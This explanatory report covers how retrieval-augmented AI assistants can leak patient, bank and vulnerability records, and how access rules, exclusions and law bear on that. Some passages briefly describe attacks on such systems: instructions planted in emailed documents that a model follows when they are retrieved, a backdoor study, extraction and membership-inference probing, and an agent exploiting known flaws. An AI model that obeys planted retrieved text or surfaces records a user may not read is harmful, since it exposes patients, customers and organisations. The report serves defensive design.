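# Keeping AI assistants that search patient, bank and vulnerability records from exposing them

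## How an assistant answers from private records, and where they can escape

A retrieval-augmented system joins a large language model to a search engine. When someone asks a question, the search engine finds the most relevant passages in a collection of documents, called the corpus, and passes them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2020, and organisations now use it widely to let staff or customers ask about their own files in ordinary language. A physician can ask about a patient's last discharge, a bank employee about a loan file, or a security analyst about an unpatched server.

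A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, up to some cut-off date, and it sometimes invents the rest. Retrieval gives it current and specific text to work from. But whenever the search selects a private record, that record enters the model's input and may appear on the user's screen. The basic design does not check whether the user is entitled to see it.

### One question, step by step

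Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance on these systems from the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK), describes the steps. Software removes clutter such as headers and page numbers, then cuts each document into passages of a few hundred words, called chunks. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, which can separate the name of a drug from its dose. A more careful method uses a language model to cut where the subject changes. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The system saves the embedding, usually with the chunk's text, in a database called the vector store.

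The same embedding model also turns each question into a list of numbers. The search compares that list with the stored ones, commonly by cosine similarity. For a question's list q and a chunk's list c, this is q·c / (|q||c|), which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. The search keeps the k closest chunks, called the top-k. The system pastes them into the prompt alongside the question, often with an instruction to answer only from the supplied text, and the language model answers. The system builds a new prompt this way for every question, without changing the model itself.

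This section and later ones use an imaginary hospital with illustrative figures. It has 50,000 patients with 20 chunks each, so its corpus holds 1,000,000 chunks. The search returns five chunks per question (k = 5), and staff ask 50,000 questions a month, so 250,000 chunks go to the model each month. A clinician who treats 100 patients is allowed to read their 2,000 chunks, or 0.2 per cent of the corpus.

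Suppose she asks what dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, Maria Keller went home on. The five closest chunks might include three from Maria's file, one from the file of a Martin Keller, and one about a stranger on the same drug. The search has still worked as designed, because it had to return the five closest chunks. The results are worse if she names nobody and asks, for example, which patients reacted badly to warfarin this year, because the ranking gives no preference to her own patients. If her patients' chunks are no more likely to match than anyone else's, each returned chunk has a 0.2 per cent chance of being one she may read, which makes 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 permitted chunks per question. She would have to ask about a hundred such questions to receive one permitted chunk, and she would receive 499 forbidden ones with it.

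### Five points of leakage

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented systems and sorts leaks by where they begin: the documents, the vector store, the retrieved chunks, the answers, or the users' own prompts. A discharge letter that mentions HIV treatment could leak at any of the first four points.

The letter may leak as a document, before any model is involved, because it sits on a shared drive that the whole hospital can open. It may also leak from the vector store if an administrator sets up the database with weak authentication that lets anyone on the network read the chunks. Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting the stored text that accompanies the embeddings.

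Leakage through retrieved chunks is harder to notice, because a chunk usually holds more than the question calls for. *RAGLeak* (2026), a paper about a hidden backdoor in such systems, gives an example from a collection of corporate emails. A user asks for the dates of a golf championship, and the normal answer gives the dates. But the retrieved email also contains several email addresses, a physical address, and telephone, fax and mobile numbers. All of these go to the model, and they stay hidden from the user only because the answer leaves them out. In the hospital, a question about the patient's follow-up appointment could bring the HIV treatment into the prompt in the same way.

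An assistant's answer can expose private information immediately, such as when it tells a billing clerk about a patient's treatment. Even a proper answer can expose information later if a copy stays in a log or cache that other people can read. Users can also put private information into the system through their prompts. For example, a nurse might type a patient's name and diagnosis into a question, which the system stores and reveals to a colleague in a later conversation.

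Where a leak begins limits how it can be fixed. Removing names from the documents protects every later stage, but the clinician can't ask about Maria Keller if no chunk contains her name. Leaving the names in keeps the search useful, but the later stages must then prevent the leak. Bodea and colleagues found no experiments that tested several defences in sequence, so there is little published evidence to guide the choice of a combination.

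The review scores each defence individually for relevance and maturity. The relevance score measures how much attention papers give a defence. Each paper adds two points if it implements the defence or gives it a section, one if it discusses it, and half a point if it only mentions it. The maturity score is the average of three shares among the papers that propose the defence: the share that publish code, the share that test on more than one dataset, and the share that discuss the cost of deployment. In the review's example, five papers proposed protecting documents with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output. One published code, three used more than one dataset and none discussed cost, so the maturity score is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0) / 3, or about 0.27.

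Access control for the vector store scored 0.65 for relevance, on a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, and 0.17 for maturity. The maturity score reflects four passes out of a possible 24 across the eight papers that proposed it. Researchers often recommend it but seldom show it working in a way that lets others check it or estimate its cost.

Access control's score of 0.17 describes how researchers publish, not how well access control works. A few papers can change such a score a great deal, and one defence in the same table reaches 1.00 because of a single paper. Relational databases have had access controls for decades. The bigger concern for a hospital is that most of the proposals against document leakage redact personal details before outside users can see them, while far fewer deal with employees who read what they should not. Very few of the 72 papers tested a live system. The review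 also covers only simple pipelines, which leaves out assistants that plan and run several searches by themselves.

### Who ends up with the record

A leaked record is most likely to reach an ordinary user with an innocent question, like the clinician who asked about warfarin. She has a valid login and no wish to see Martin Keller's file. *PrivacyBench* (2025) tested personalised assistants in a similar situation. They revealed secrets in 15.28 per cent of interactions in which nobody had asked for them directly, because a conversation about a hobby or a mutual acquaintance was enough to make the search fetch private material. That rate does not carry over to a hospital, but the mechanism does, because both kinds of system choose text by similarity of meaning.

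Someone who probes the system on purpose, such as an employee curious about a neighbour or a bank customer trying to reach other customers' files, may have the same login as an ordinary user. They can ask a long series of questions designed to make the system repeat the records it searches (an extraction attack), or try to find out only whether a particular person is in them (membership inference). At a clinic for addiction or HIV, confirming that someone has a record would itself be a serious disclosure.

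The outsider has no login and may never ask a question. He breaks into the vector store, where even embeddings stored without the original text can be used to recover much of it, or intercepts chunks on their way to a model that another company hosts. He may also email the hospital a planted instruction, which the model follows when the search retrieves it. *Privacy Challenges and Solutions in RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Healthcare Chatbots* (Guan, Kwok and colleagues, 2025) points out that building a corpus makes such attacks more rewarding, because it gathers records from many places into one store, where a single breach can expose them all.

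*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies adversaries by their access to the system and their prior knowledge of its data. This gives four types: "observers" and "insiders", each with or without prior knowledge. An observer can only send questions and read answers, while an insider can inspect components such as the embeddings. Because the terms refer to system access, a hospital employee who has only a chat window is an observer, and a burglar with a copy of the vector store has an insider's access. Employees are also likely to have the prior knowledge that makes probing effective, such as a patient's name and the date of a visit.

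### The case for retrieval, and what it takes for granted

A hospital could instead train the model on its records. Their content would then pass into the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. There is strong evidence against doing this. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had been further trained on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small family practices. When given the sort of detail found in an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of the latest visit, provider and practice), the model reproduced passages of the patient's notes word for word in 95.9 per cent of its outputs, drawing on 2.81 different notes on average.

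The outputs also revealed diagnoses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV at distinguishing patients who had the diagnosis in their records from those who did not. But about 36 per cent of the matching text was inconsequential template wording, and Ronaghi and colleagues had deliberately chosen patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis to estimate an upper bound on the harm. When given only public facts such as age and occupation, the model revealed almost nothing.

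Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to make diagnoses. The models improved at diagnosis but also regenerated 3,192 items of legally protected health information. The researchers read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of other sensitive information, such as family relationships and treatment details, that the standard legal categories do not cover.

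Retrieval leaves the records in a database, where an administrator can find, correct and delete them. DSK adds that a database can restrict access to its contents by role, but a language model cannot determine which user may see which information. A hospital that trained one model on all 1,000,000 chunks would give all staff the same weights. To keep the clinician to her 2,000 chunks this way, it would need a separate model for her, and a new one whenever her list of patients changed.

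Deleting a record is simpler with retrieval than erasing it from a model's weights, which remains a research problem, but it still involves more than removing the document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists what an erasure has to reach: the document, its chunks, their embeddings, any cached answer that cites it and any summary made from it. For one patient of the imaginary hospital, that means 20 chunks, 20 embeddings and an unknown number of saved answers. Finding them requires a map from each person to each chunk about them, which most organisations don't keep.

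Some advocates go further and treat retrieval itself as a safeguard. In *An Additional Layer of Security Against Privacy-Related Risks*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Tejas Mathai, a staff scientist at the US National Institutes of Health, argues that retrieval adds security because the system can filter what reaches the model, check answers against their sources, and refuse when it detects theft. A plain pipeline has none of these features, so someone has to build them. The article also says that the external database need not contain any patient information. That is true of assistants that look up clinical guidelines, as most of the healthcare chatbots in the review by Guan and colleagues do, but not of those built to search patients' files.

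Some experimental evidence suggests that retrieval can reduce leaks of private data memorized in training. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tried to extract real email addresses and telephone numbers from three older, fairly small models whose training data contained them. Adding retrieval from a set of Wikipedia articles cut disclosures by 74 to 83 per cent when the system cleared the conversation after each turn, but by only 26 to 38 per cent when it kept the full conversation, as chat assistants commonly do. Random passages of the same length produced most of the benefit in the first case and roughly half or more in the second, so much of the effect comes from the extra text and not from what the search found. The experiment did not test leaks from the searched documents, because the Wikipedia articles contained none of the targeted details, whereas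 a corpus of patient records would contain many private details.

The argument for retrieval therefore depends on the search returning only chunks that the person asking may read. The pipeline described above does not ensure this, because it compares numbers without checking who is asking. DSK explicitly requires employees to hold the correct role before they send a query. Instructing the model to respect privacy is a poor substitute for such a check. In *PrivacyBench*, a prompt that did so lowered leakage under direct questioning from 16.31 to 5.43 per cent, but the search still fetched inappropriate material more than 60 per cent of the time.

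Retrieval without an access check on the search arguably exposes patients more than training a model on their records would. Ronaghi and colleagues had to give the model they tested a name, a birth date and the details of a visit before it reproduced its notes, whereas anyone using an unrestricted search can get the current text of a record by asking a question on the right subject. The advantage of retrieval for the clinician with 100 patients depends on keeping the other 998,000 chunks out of her results.

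## Deciding what may be searched, and by whom, in health, finance and security

The clinician in the imaginary hospital may read 2,000 chunks under the rule that she sees the records of the patients she treats. Before software can apply such a rule, somebody has to adopt it, settle its exceptions and decide which records the assistant should search. Law and professional agreements cover some of these decisions. But legislators mostly had in mind people who open one file at a time, so whoever sets up an assistant must work out how the rules apply to a search across every file at once.

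### Patient records

Guan and colleagues write that healthcare assistants handle material including demographic details, clinical histories, laboratory results, medication lists and free-text notes, along with internal information such as supplier contracts and staffing models. The same fact tends to appear in several of these. A patient's HIV infection may appear in the diagnosis list, a blood test, a social worker's note and an insurance claim, and the medication list can suggest it even if no one recorded the diagnosis. Darapaneni and colleagues treat permission to read data and permission to draw inferences from it as separate parts of a system's authority. If a hospital hides the diagnosis field but leaves the medication list open, it restricts reading the diagnosis but not inferring it.

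Patients whose HIV status is disclosed can lose a job or a relationship, or be put in danger, and the person who looks at their records is often someone who works at the hospital. In 2023 Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington state paid $240,000 to settle a federal investigation into 23 security guards who had used their logins to look at the records of 419 people. The guards had to open those records one by one, whereas an unrestricted assistant would have searched and summarised them on request.

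The main US rule is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which binds hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. Its "minimum necessary" standard requires them, for most purposes, to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request no more health information than the purpose needs. *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (Network for Public Health Law, 2025) reports that automated reporting from electronic records has prompted new questions about the standard from public health staff. A search assistant raises a similar difficulty, because software selects the text and no person judges how much is enough. Retrieval with a fixed top-k fits the standard badly because it returns the same number of chunks, say five, even when one would answer the question.

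The standard does not apply when a provider requests records from another organisation for treatment, or receives them for that purpose. It does apply when a physician searches her own hospital's records, because that is an internal use, so the common shorthand "doctors are exempt" is too broad. For internal uses, the hospital must identify which classes of staff need access, to which categories of information and under what conditions. It may decide that treating physicians need the whole chart, but it must make that decision and then know who is treating whom. Hospitals usually infer that from an appointment, an admission, a referral or a place on the care team. These go out of date, so the access rule also needs an end point, such as 90 days after discharge (an illustrative figure).

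Any such rule needs an exception for emergencies. A clinician treating an unconscious man she has never seen before needs to know his allergies immediately. HIPAA's Security Rule, which covers the protection of electronic records, requires a procedure for emergency access. Many hospitals provide an override that staff call "breaking the glass". The clinician states a reason, the record opens, and someone reviews the access afterwards. In an assistant, the override should open only that patient's file, for a few hours. This would raise the number of chunks she may search from 2,000 to 2,020, whereas removing the filter would open all 1,000,000.

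Some records need stricter treatment than the rest of the chart, such as psychotherapy notes, which have special protection under HIPAA. These are a therapist's notes on the content of a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the medical record. Diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment plans fall outside the definition and can stay searchable. Most uses of the notes by anyone other than the therapist require the patient's written authorisation. Because the definition requires separation, a hospital that copied the notes into its general corpus might weaken their legal protection as well as expose them. Exposure can lead to extortion, as it did in 2020, when someone who had the stolen therapy records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients.

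A separate US regulation, Part 2, covers records from federally assisted addiction programmes. The health department (HHS) amended it in 2024 to bring it closer to HIPAA, and Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices* gives 16 February 2026 as the deadline for programmes to revise their privacy notices. A patient can now sign one consent that covers future treatment, payment and administration, but nobody may use the records against the patient in legal proceedings without specific consent or a court order. A hospital that makes these records searchable therefore has to mark which chunks came from such a programme and whether the patient has consented.

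HHS published a revised HIPAA Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. The congressional auditor GAO gives its effective date as 19 January 2027 (*Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026). Pennic reports that organisations then have 180 days, until mid-July 2027, to comply (*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). The rule's new definition of an electronic health record includes imaging, laboratory and billing data. A hospital that writes its search permission as "may search the health record" should check whether it intends to allow searches of all three.

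HHS originally proposed lifting the minimum necessary standard for some disclosures for care coordination. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *HHS Proposes to Modernize HIPAA to Facilitate Care Coordination and Case Management*, the proposed exception would have covered only work on an individual's care. It would not have justified searching everyone's records for a diagnosis. Anyone hoping to rely on the exception would need to confirm that it appears in the final text.

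The update to the Security Rule is further off, so the existing rule applies for now. HHS proposed the update in January 2025. It would require encryption and an inventory of the technology that handles patient data, among other things. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The law firm McDermott reported in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) that the government has since reclassified the update as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for a final decision from May 2026 to July 2027. In *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine took the new date as a sign that HHS has not given up on the update, but warned that such dates often move.

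The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which organisations may process only on listed grounds such as explicit consent or the provision of care. It also generally forbids them to reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The German authorities (DSK) turn this into a design requirement that employees who use the system for several purposes have a separate role for each. A physician who also runs a study would have two roles and would choose one before asking a question. The DSK also want the stored data divided by tenant or function, for example by department, and advise checking during preparation whether documents need splitting for this. A discharge letter that mixes clinical findings with billing details is an obvious candidate for splitting.

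The DSK raises two further problems that have no close parallel in HIPAA. First, before any search, a hospital that collected records to treat patients has to ask whether turning them into embeddings, which prepares them for a language model and for search by meaning, still serves that purpose. Second, after a search, the model may combine a retrieved record with something it learned about the same person in training. If the patient is a local politician, the answer could merge the chart with old news reports, and the reader might not be able to tell. The DSK still accepts that such systems can process health data when the legal requirements are met, provided that nobody trains the model on the records.

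Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD) adds in *AI in a nutshell 1* that an organisation with a strictly separated and properly configured system need not fear exposing internal information to other users of the same language model. This assurance covers exposure to the hosting company's other customers, but not to colleagues within the organisation.

Suppose the clinician asks, "Which of my patients have HIV?", and 200 of the hospital's 50,000 patients do, including three of her 100 (illustrative figures). If she asks in order to treat them, the hospital may answer, subject to any stricter state law on HIV information, such as New York's. The assistant should search only her own patients' records, but similarity search is still the wrong tool. The five closest chunks could all come from one infected man's file, or from that of a woman who tested negative and takes antiretroviral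 drugs to prevent infection, so the list might omit two infected patients or include one without HIV. A better design searches the diagnosis field of her current patients' records, returns the three names with the source of each, and logs the request.

A billing clerk doesn't treat patients, so "my patients" doesn't apply to her. She may well see an HIV code while handling a patient's claim, because the insurer needs it, but no billing task requires a list of every patient with HIV. The hospital should let her look up the codes on accounts assigned to her and exclude clinical notes from her searches. If she asks for a list of patients with HIV, the assistant can decline in the same words whatever the records contain.

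A researcher may need to know whether the hospital has enough patients with HIV for a study. The assistant can answer "200" without naming anyone. To get the names, the researcher normally needs the patients' authorisation or a waiver from a review board, and should then receive an approved extract outside the assistant. If only two of the 200 are over 80, reporting that count comes close to identifying them. The US Medicare agency bars users of its data from publishing counts from 1 to 10 for this reason. Hiding small counts is not enough, because the researcher could ask how many patients with HIV are 80 or younger, receive 198, and subtract that from 200. The hospital would do better to offer a fixed set of counts than to let the assistant compute any count on demand.

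### Bank records

A bank's searchable records might include account statements, loan applications with tax returns attached, passport scans, notes of telephone calls, merger files and the compliance department's correspondence. A leaked tax return exposes a customer to fraud, and a leaked merger plan harms investors who unknowingly trade against someone who has read it. Leaked correspondence about suspected money laundering can alert the suspect to move the money.

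The starting point for ordinary customer data in the United States is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule under the act covers lenders, mortgage brokers and other financial firms that are not banks. These firms must limit each authorised user to the customer information their duties require, and monitor what users do. They must also dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless they have a legitimate need to keep it. Banks follow comparable standards from their own regulators. In practice, this means limiting searches to a client list, much like a clinician's patient list. A relationship manager with 60 business clients should be able to search only those clients' files, and a fraud analyst should see an account when she is assigned a case about it.

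Regulators have so far mostly applied existing duties to AI assistants. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, said in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that its member firms' leading use of generative AI was summarising documents and extracting information from them. It also warned that AI agents working with sensitive data might unintentionally store, disclose or misuse it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess the risk of each. Banks still have to decide for themselves which employees may retrieve which files.

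Merger files need a different kind of limit. US securities law requires brokers to maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of important information that is not yet public. Banks that both advise companies and trade shares therefore separate the two businesses with an information barrier, which employees may cross only with the compliance department's approval. Suppose a trader asks an assistant what the bank has on Calder Steel, an imaginary company, and the assistant returns a passage from the merger team's draft valuation. She has done nothing wrong, but she now holds inside information, and the bank may have to stop her trading the shares. Giving the file a code name offers little protection, because a search by meaning can still match her question to the valuation's description of the company's products and revenue.

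In the European Union, companies and their advisers must keep a list of everyone with access to inside information. If 2,000 employees could retrieve a merger valuation through a bank's search index, the bank would struggle to show that its list of 15 people was accurate (both figures are illustrative). The barrier between traders and the merger team has to divide the search index, so that a trader's search never includes the merger team's files.

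An assistant can reveal confidential information by not answering. Bank compliance departments keep a watch list of companies about which the bank holds inside information, and they keep it secret because a company's presence on it suggests a deal. If the assistant answers a trader's questions about every steel company except Calder, she can infer that Calder is on the list.

US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, when they detect certain transactions that may involve crime, in most cases within 30 days. Federal law forbids the bank and its employees to disclose a report or any information that would reveal that one exists, with criminal penalties of up to five years in prison. The underlying facts, such as a series of cash deposits, are not themselves secret. When FinCEN revised its rule in 2010, it said banks should also keep confidential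 any document stating that they had not filed a report. If a bank freely said this about customers it had not reported, its refusal to say so about others would reveal that it had reported them.

The same reasoning applies to an assistant, and simple arithmetic shows how strongly. Take an illustrative bank with 10,000 business clients that has filed reports on 100 of them, or 1 per cent. If the assistant refuses to discuss exactly those 100, a refusal reveals the report with certainty. Suppose it also refuses for 300 other clients because of lawsuits or pending deals. By Bayes' rule,

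P(report | refusal) = P(refusal | report) × P(report) / P(refusal) = 1 × 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25.

A refusal raises the probability of a report from 1 per cent to 25 per cent. The probability stays at 1 per cent only if the assistant responds in the same way for all 10,000 clients. Any other visible difference, such as a slower reply, a note that some results are hidden, or a missing citation number, has the same effect as a refusal.

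A bank's relationship manager is due to meet the owner of Harbour Foods, a client, on Thursday. One of the company's transfers is on hold, and the bank has filed a report about its cash deposits. The manager asks the assistant why the transfer has stopped and whether anything is wrong with the client. The bank could let the search find the report and instruct the model not to mention it. In *PrivacyBench*, such an instruction reduced leakage but did not end it, and here a single leak could be a crime. The bank could instead block the report and tell the manager that she lacks permission to see some results, but that would reveal nearly as much as a leak.

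The bank should instead leave the report and the investigation file out of the records the assistant can search. The assistant can then answer from what the manager may already see: the transfer's status (in the standard wording for every held payment), the payments desk's number, and her own notes from the last meeting. Because it cannot retrieve the report or the file, it needs no special refusal for questions about Harbour Foods. If she needs to know more, she can call the compliance officer, who can judge what to tell her.

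The bank has to keep more than the report itself out of the index, because an investigation also leaves traces in ordinary files. A compliance analyst may have emailed a branch for copies of the client's invoices, or put the client's name in a shared calendar entry for a review committee. Someone may have noted on the account that the police asked the bank to keep it open. Before the bank indexes shared mailboxes and account notes, it has to find such material and move it into the investigators' own system. It should grant access to that system by named case rather than by department, because some reports concern the bank's own employees.

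### Security findings

A security team's records describe its organisation's weak points. They may include scans that list unpatched servers, tickets about newly discovered flaws, reports from hired testers who broke in, network diagrams and accounts of past incidents. Leaking them harms the organisation first and, if it makes software, everyone who runs that software. A leaked warning from a partner can also expose that partner's customers.

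An incident report can be inside information. In 2017 Jun Ying, an executive at the credit bureau Equifax, worked out from requests for help with an unnamed client's breach that the victim was Equifax itself. He sold his shares before Equifax announced the breach, avoided losses of more than $117,000 and later went to prison for insider trading. Ying had to infer the breach because nobody had shown him an incident report, but an assistant that summarised the team's tickets would have revealed it to him.

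A breach at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, shows how useful a collection of vulnerability records can be to a thief. In September 2015 Mozilla disclosed that someone had stolen a privileged user's password for its bug tracker, apparently because the user had reused it on another site that was breached. The intruder had access from at least September 2014 and reached 185 non-public bugs. Of these, 110 were private for reasons unrelated to security, 22 were minor security problems and 53 were severe flaws. Mozilla had fixed 43 of the severe flaws before the intruder saw them. Attackers could have used the other ten against people with fully updated browsers, one of them for as long as 335 days. Mozilla believed that someone had used one flaw from the tracker to collect private data from visitors to a Russian news site.

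The intruder had a valid login, so a permission check would have let him through. Mozilla responded by requiring two-factor authentication from privileged users, reducing the number of those users, and limiting what each could do. An assistant that searches the tracker would make such a theft quicker. Someone had to pick out the ten dangerous bugs from the 185, but the assistant could find them in response to one question about severe flaws with no fix.

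AI that writes exploits makes a leaked vulnerability record even more harmful, because it makes it easier to go from knowing about a flaw to exploiting it. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang, 2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws. The agent exploited 87 per cent of them when given their published descriptions, but only 7 per cent without the descriptions. The test was small, and it used public descriptions, whereas an internal ticket often gives more detail, sometimes including steps to reproduce the fault. Models have improved greatly since then, and the strongest now find flaws for themselves.

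Scan results remain worth keeping secret however good attackers' tools become. An outsider cannot download a company's internal network to study, so a list of which servers lack which patches would still be valuable. Secrecy may matter less for flaws in widely available software, which anyone can examine and attackers could rediscover without the tickets. A leaked ticket is also more dangerous if attackers can exploit it quickly. The team may patch first if developing a working exploit takes weeks, but not if it takes an hour.

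Access to vulnerability records depends more on agreements between security teams than on statutes. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately and observes an embargo, keeping it secret while the maker prepares a fix. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University 45, and the private list that Linux distributors use to coordinate no more than 14. Anyone who leaks a flaw early puts users at risk and may not be told about later ones. Each embargoed chunk should therefore be stored with its release date. The restriction should end on that date, because defenders then need the information as quickly as possible.

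Teams label the warnings they share using the Traffic Light Protocol, which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender chooses the label. TLP:RED restricts a message to the individuals who received it. TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows them to share it with people in their organisation who need it, and TLP:AMBER extends that to the organisation's clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The labels are not legally binding in themselves and depend on trust between the teams.

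Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels can be lost when a retrieval-augmented system prepares its documents. The protocol puts the label in the header and footer of each page, which the preparation software removes, so a warning marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT can enter the vector store as unmarked chunks. The software must read the label before cleaning the page and attach it to every chunk. TLP:RED material should not enter a shared corpus at all, since the sender meant it only for particular people.

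Suppose a company hires a contractor to patch its payroll server, and he asks the assistant what is wrong with it. The five closest chunks are two scan findings about that server, one about a neighbouring server with the same software, an embargoed supplier warning marked AMBER+STRICT, and an incident report from last year that quotes an administrator's password. He needs the two scan findings. The neighbouring server is somebody else's job, and the incident report would not help him. The company should tie his access to the repair ticket, so that he can retrieve open findings on that one server until the ticket closes.

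It is harder to decide whether the contractor may see the embargoed warning, because FIRST defines an organisation by formal membership and common policies, and a contractor may or may not count. If the flaw affects his work, the company should ask the supplier whether he may be told. Telling him to switch off a particular feature without saying why would not avoid the label's restriction, because an experienced engineer could guess where the flaw is. Until the supplier agrees, an employee should make that change. The company should replace the password and remove the old one from the report, whether or not the contractor had asked.

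The rule for searching one server's findings does not extend to searching many servers at once. A finding about the payroll server helps the person who repairs it, but the same information about all 4,000 servers (an illustrative number) would show an attacker which machines to target. Few people need to ask the assistant for every unpatched machine, and those who do can use the scanning tool directly, with its own login.

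### Records to leave out altogether

An assistant cannot reveal a record that neither its corpus nor its model contains, even if permissions fail or staff lose their passwords. DSK treat choosing documents as a way to meet the GDPR's duty to keep personal data to a minimum, and advise removing or anonymising personal details that the system does not need. The strongest candidates for exclusion are records whose existence is secret, such as suspicious activity reports, because if the assistant treats them differently, a refusal can reveal that they exist, however it is worded. Passwords and encryption keys should also be excluded, since anyone who reads one can use it. The case for excluding psychotherapy notes is that the therapist already has them and almost nobody else has a right to read them.

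Leaving records out of the search can make the assistant's answers wrong, most clearly in medicine. Suppose a hospital excludes all addiction records, and a surgeon asks whether a patient takes anything that would interact with morphine. The assistant finds nothing and answers no, although the patient is on methadone. The same error can happen with allergies and other prescriptions whenever a source is missing. This is a good reason to keep addiction treatment searchable for the treating team where the patient has consented, and to mark it so that nobody else retrieves it. It is also a reason to state under every answer which kinds of record the assistant does not search. This notice must be identical for every patient, because a notice that appeared only when a hidden record existed would reveal that the record exists.

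Before approving a source, the owner of the records can ask who would be worse off if the assistant could not search it. For the items in the last column below, it is usually a small group who can already access them another way. The owner can add other material to the corpus with permissions attached, provided that the permissions are correct and the software enforces them on each search.

| Field | Most sensitive item | Deciding rule | Leave out of the corpus |
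|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Psychotherapy notes; then HIV status and addiction treatment | Minimum necessary, with a current treatment relationship for clinicians; in Europe, a role for each purpose | Psychotherapy notes; addiction records where the required consent is missing |
| Finance | The existence of a suspicious activity report | Secrecy of the report and of anything that would reveal it; need to know for customer files; information barriers for deals | Reports, investigation files and their traces in email and account notes; the watch list |
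| Security | Severe flaws with no fix, linked to named systems | The embargo date and the sender's Traffic Light Protocol label; an open repair ticket for each system | Passwords and keys; TLP:RED messages; steps to reproduce a flaw that has no fix |

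## Correcting permissions that were already too wide

An assistant often inherits permissions that are already too wide. Staff save a file to the wrong site, share a folder with the whole company to save time, or add a department to a group and never remove it. Microsoft uses the term "oversharing" for cases where employees have access to files their jobs do not require, usually through an oversight. An assistant can follow every permission in such a system and still show a list of planned redundancies to the people on it.

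The best-documented case is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's email, chats and files. Many of the files are in SharePoint, where teams keep shared documents on "sites". Microsoft has sold more than 30 million Copilot licences, according to *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026). Microsoft states that Copilot shows users only the organisation's data they already have permission to view.

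### How a permitted search exposes a secret

Microsoft demonstrates the problem in a training video. Adele, a fictional sales employee whose customers want to know about future products, asks Copilot for the 2025 product plans. Copilot returns several confidential documents, with links that open them. The answer also mentions a project code-named Thunderbolt, which she had not asked about, and Copilot suggests a follow-up question that leads her to the project's specifications and prices. Meanwhile, the planning team, which keeps its work on a private site, notices strangers opening the document.

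Several settings can have this effect. A site's owner can make it public, which in SharePoint means open to everyone in the organisation. Someone can share a file with the built-in group "Everyone except external users", which opens it to all staff. Microsoft also lists broken inheritance, where a file or folder has its own permissions that no longer match those of its site, so a private site can contain a document that the whole company can read.

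A company-wide sharing link lets any employee open a file, but Copilot cannot find the file for an employee until they have opened the link. Pasting the link into an email to a large group can count as opening it for every recipient. By contrast, a file shared with "Everyone except external users" immediately becomes searchable for all staff.

### Whether the assistant causes the exposure

Microsoft says that Copilot reveals oversharing but does not cause it. In its guidance for administrators, it warns that users may blame Copilot for exposing files that colleagues had already shared too broadly, and in its video it notes that everyday search can expose the same material. Removing Copilot would still leave those files open to everyone who has access to them.

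The opposing argument is that such files used to be protected by being hard to find. Slashdot, relaying a press report, describes companies that had opened their personnel software to all staff because choosing who should have access was too much trouble. This did little harm until Copilot let ordinary employees find the documents. Some customers then discovered that staff could read an executive's inbox.

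Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, put the argument most fully in Fortune. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes him as saying that permission systems were designed for people and assumed that enough friction would deter the curious, whereas AI agents do not get tired or frustrated. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it profits if companies believe this, and Bargury gave no figures for the "many cases" of exposure that Zenity had seen. But Redmond, an independent writer on Microsoft 365, also concludes that security in these systems depended more on obscurity than on planning before Copilot.

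A file with overly wide permissions may still have few unwanted readers because it is hard to find. Suppose 11,985 employees can open a merger file that they do not need. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of coming across it by browsing, the bank should expect about one unwanted reader every eight years. If an assistant raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, the bank should expect about one a month. Both rates are illustrative. The permission is equally wrong in both cases, but the bank could easily have overlooked it without the assistant.

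SharePoint had a search box long before Copilot, which somewhat weakens the argument from effort. But a person using a search box has to think of the right words, and Adele did not know the name Thunderbolt until Copilot supplied it.

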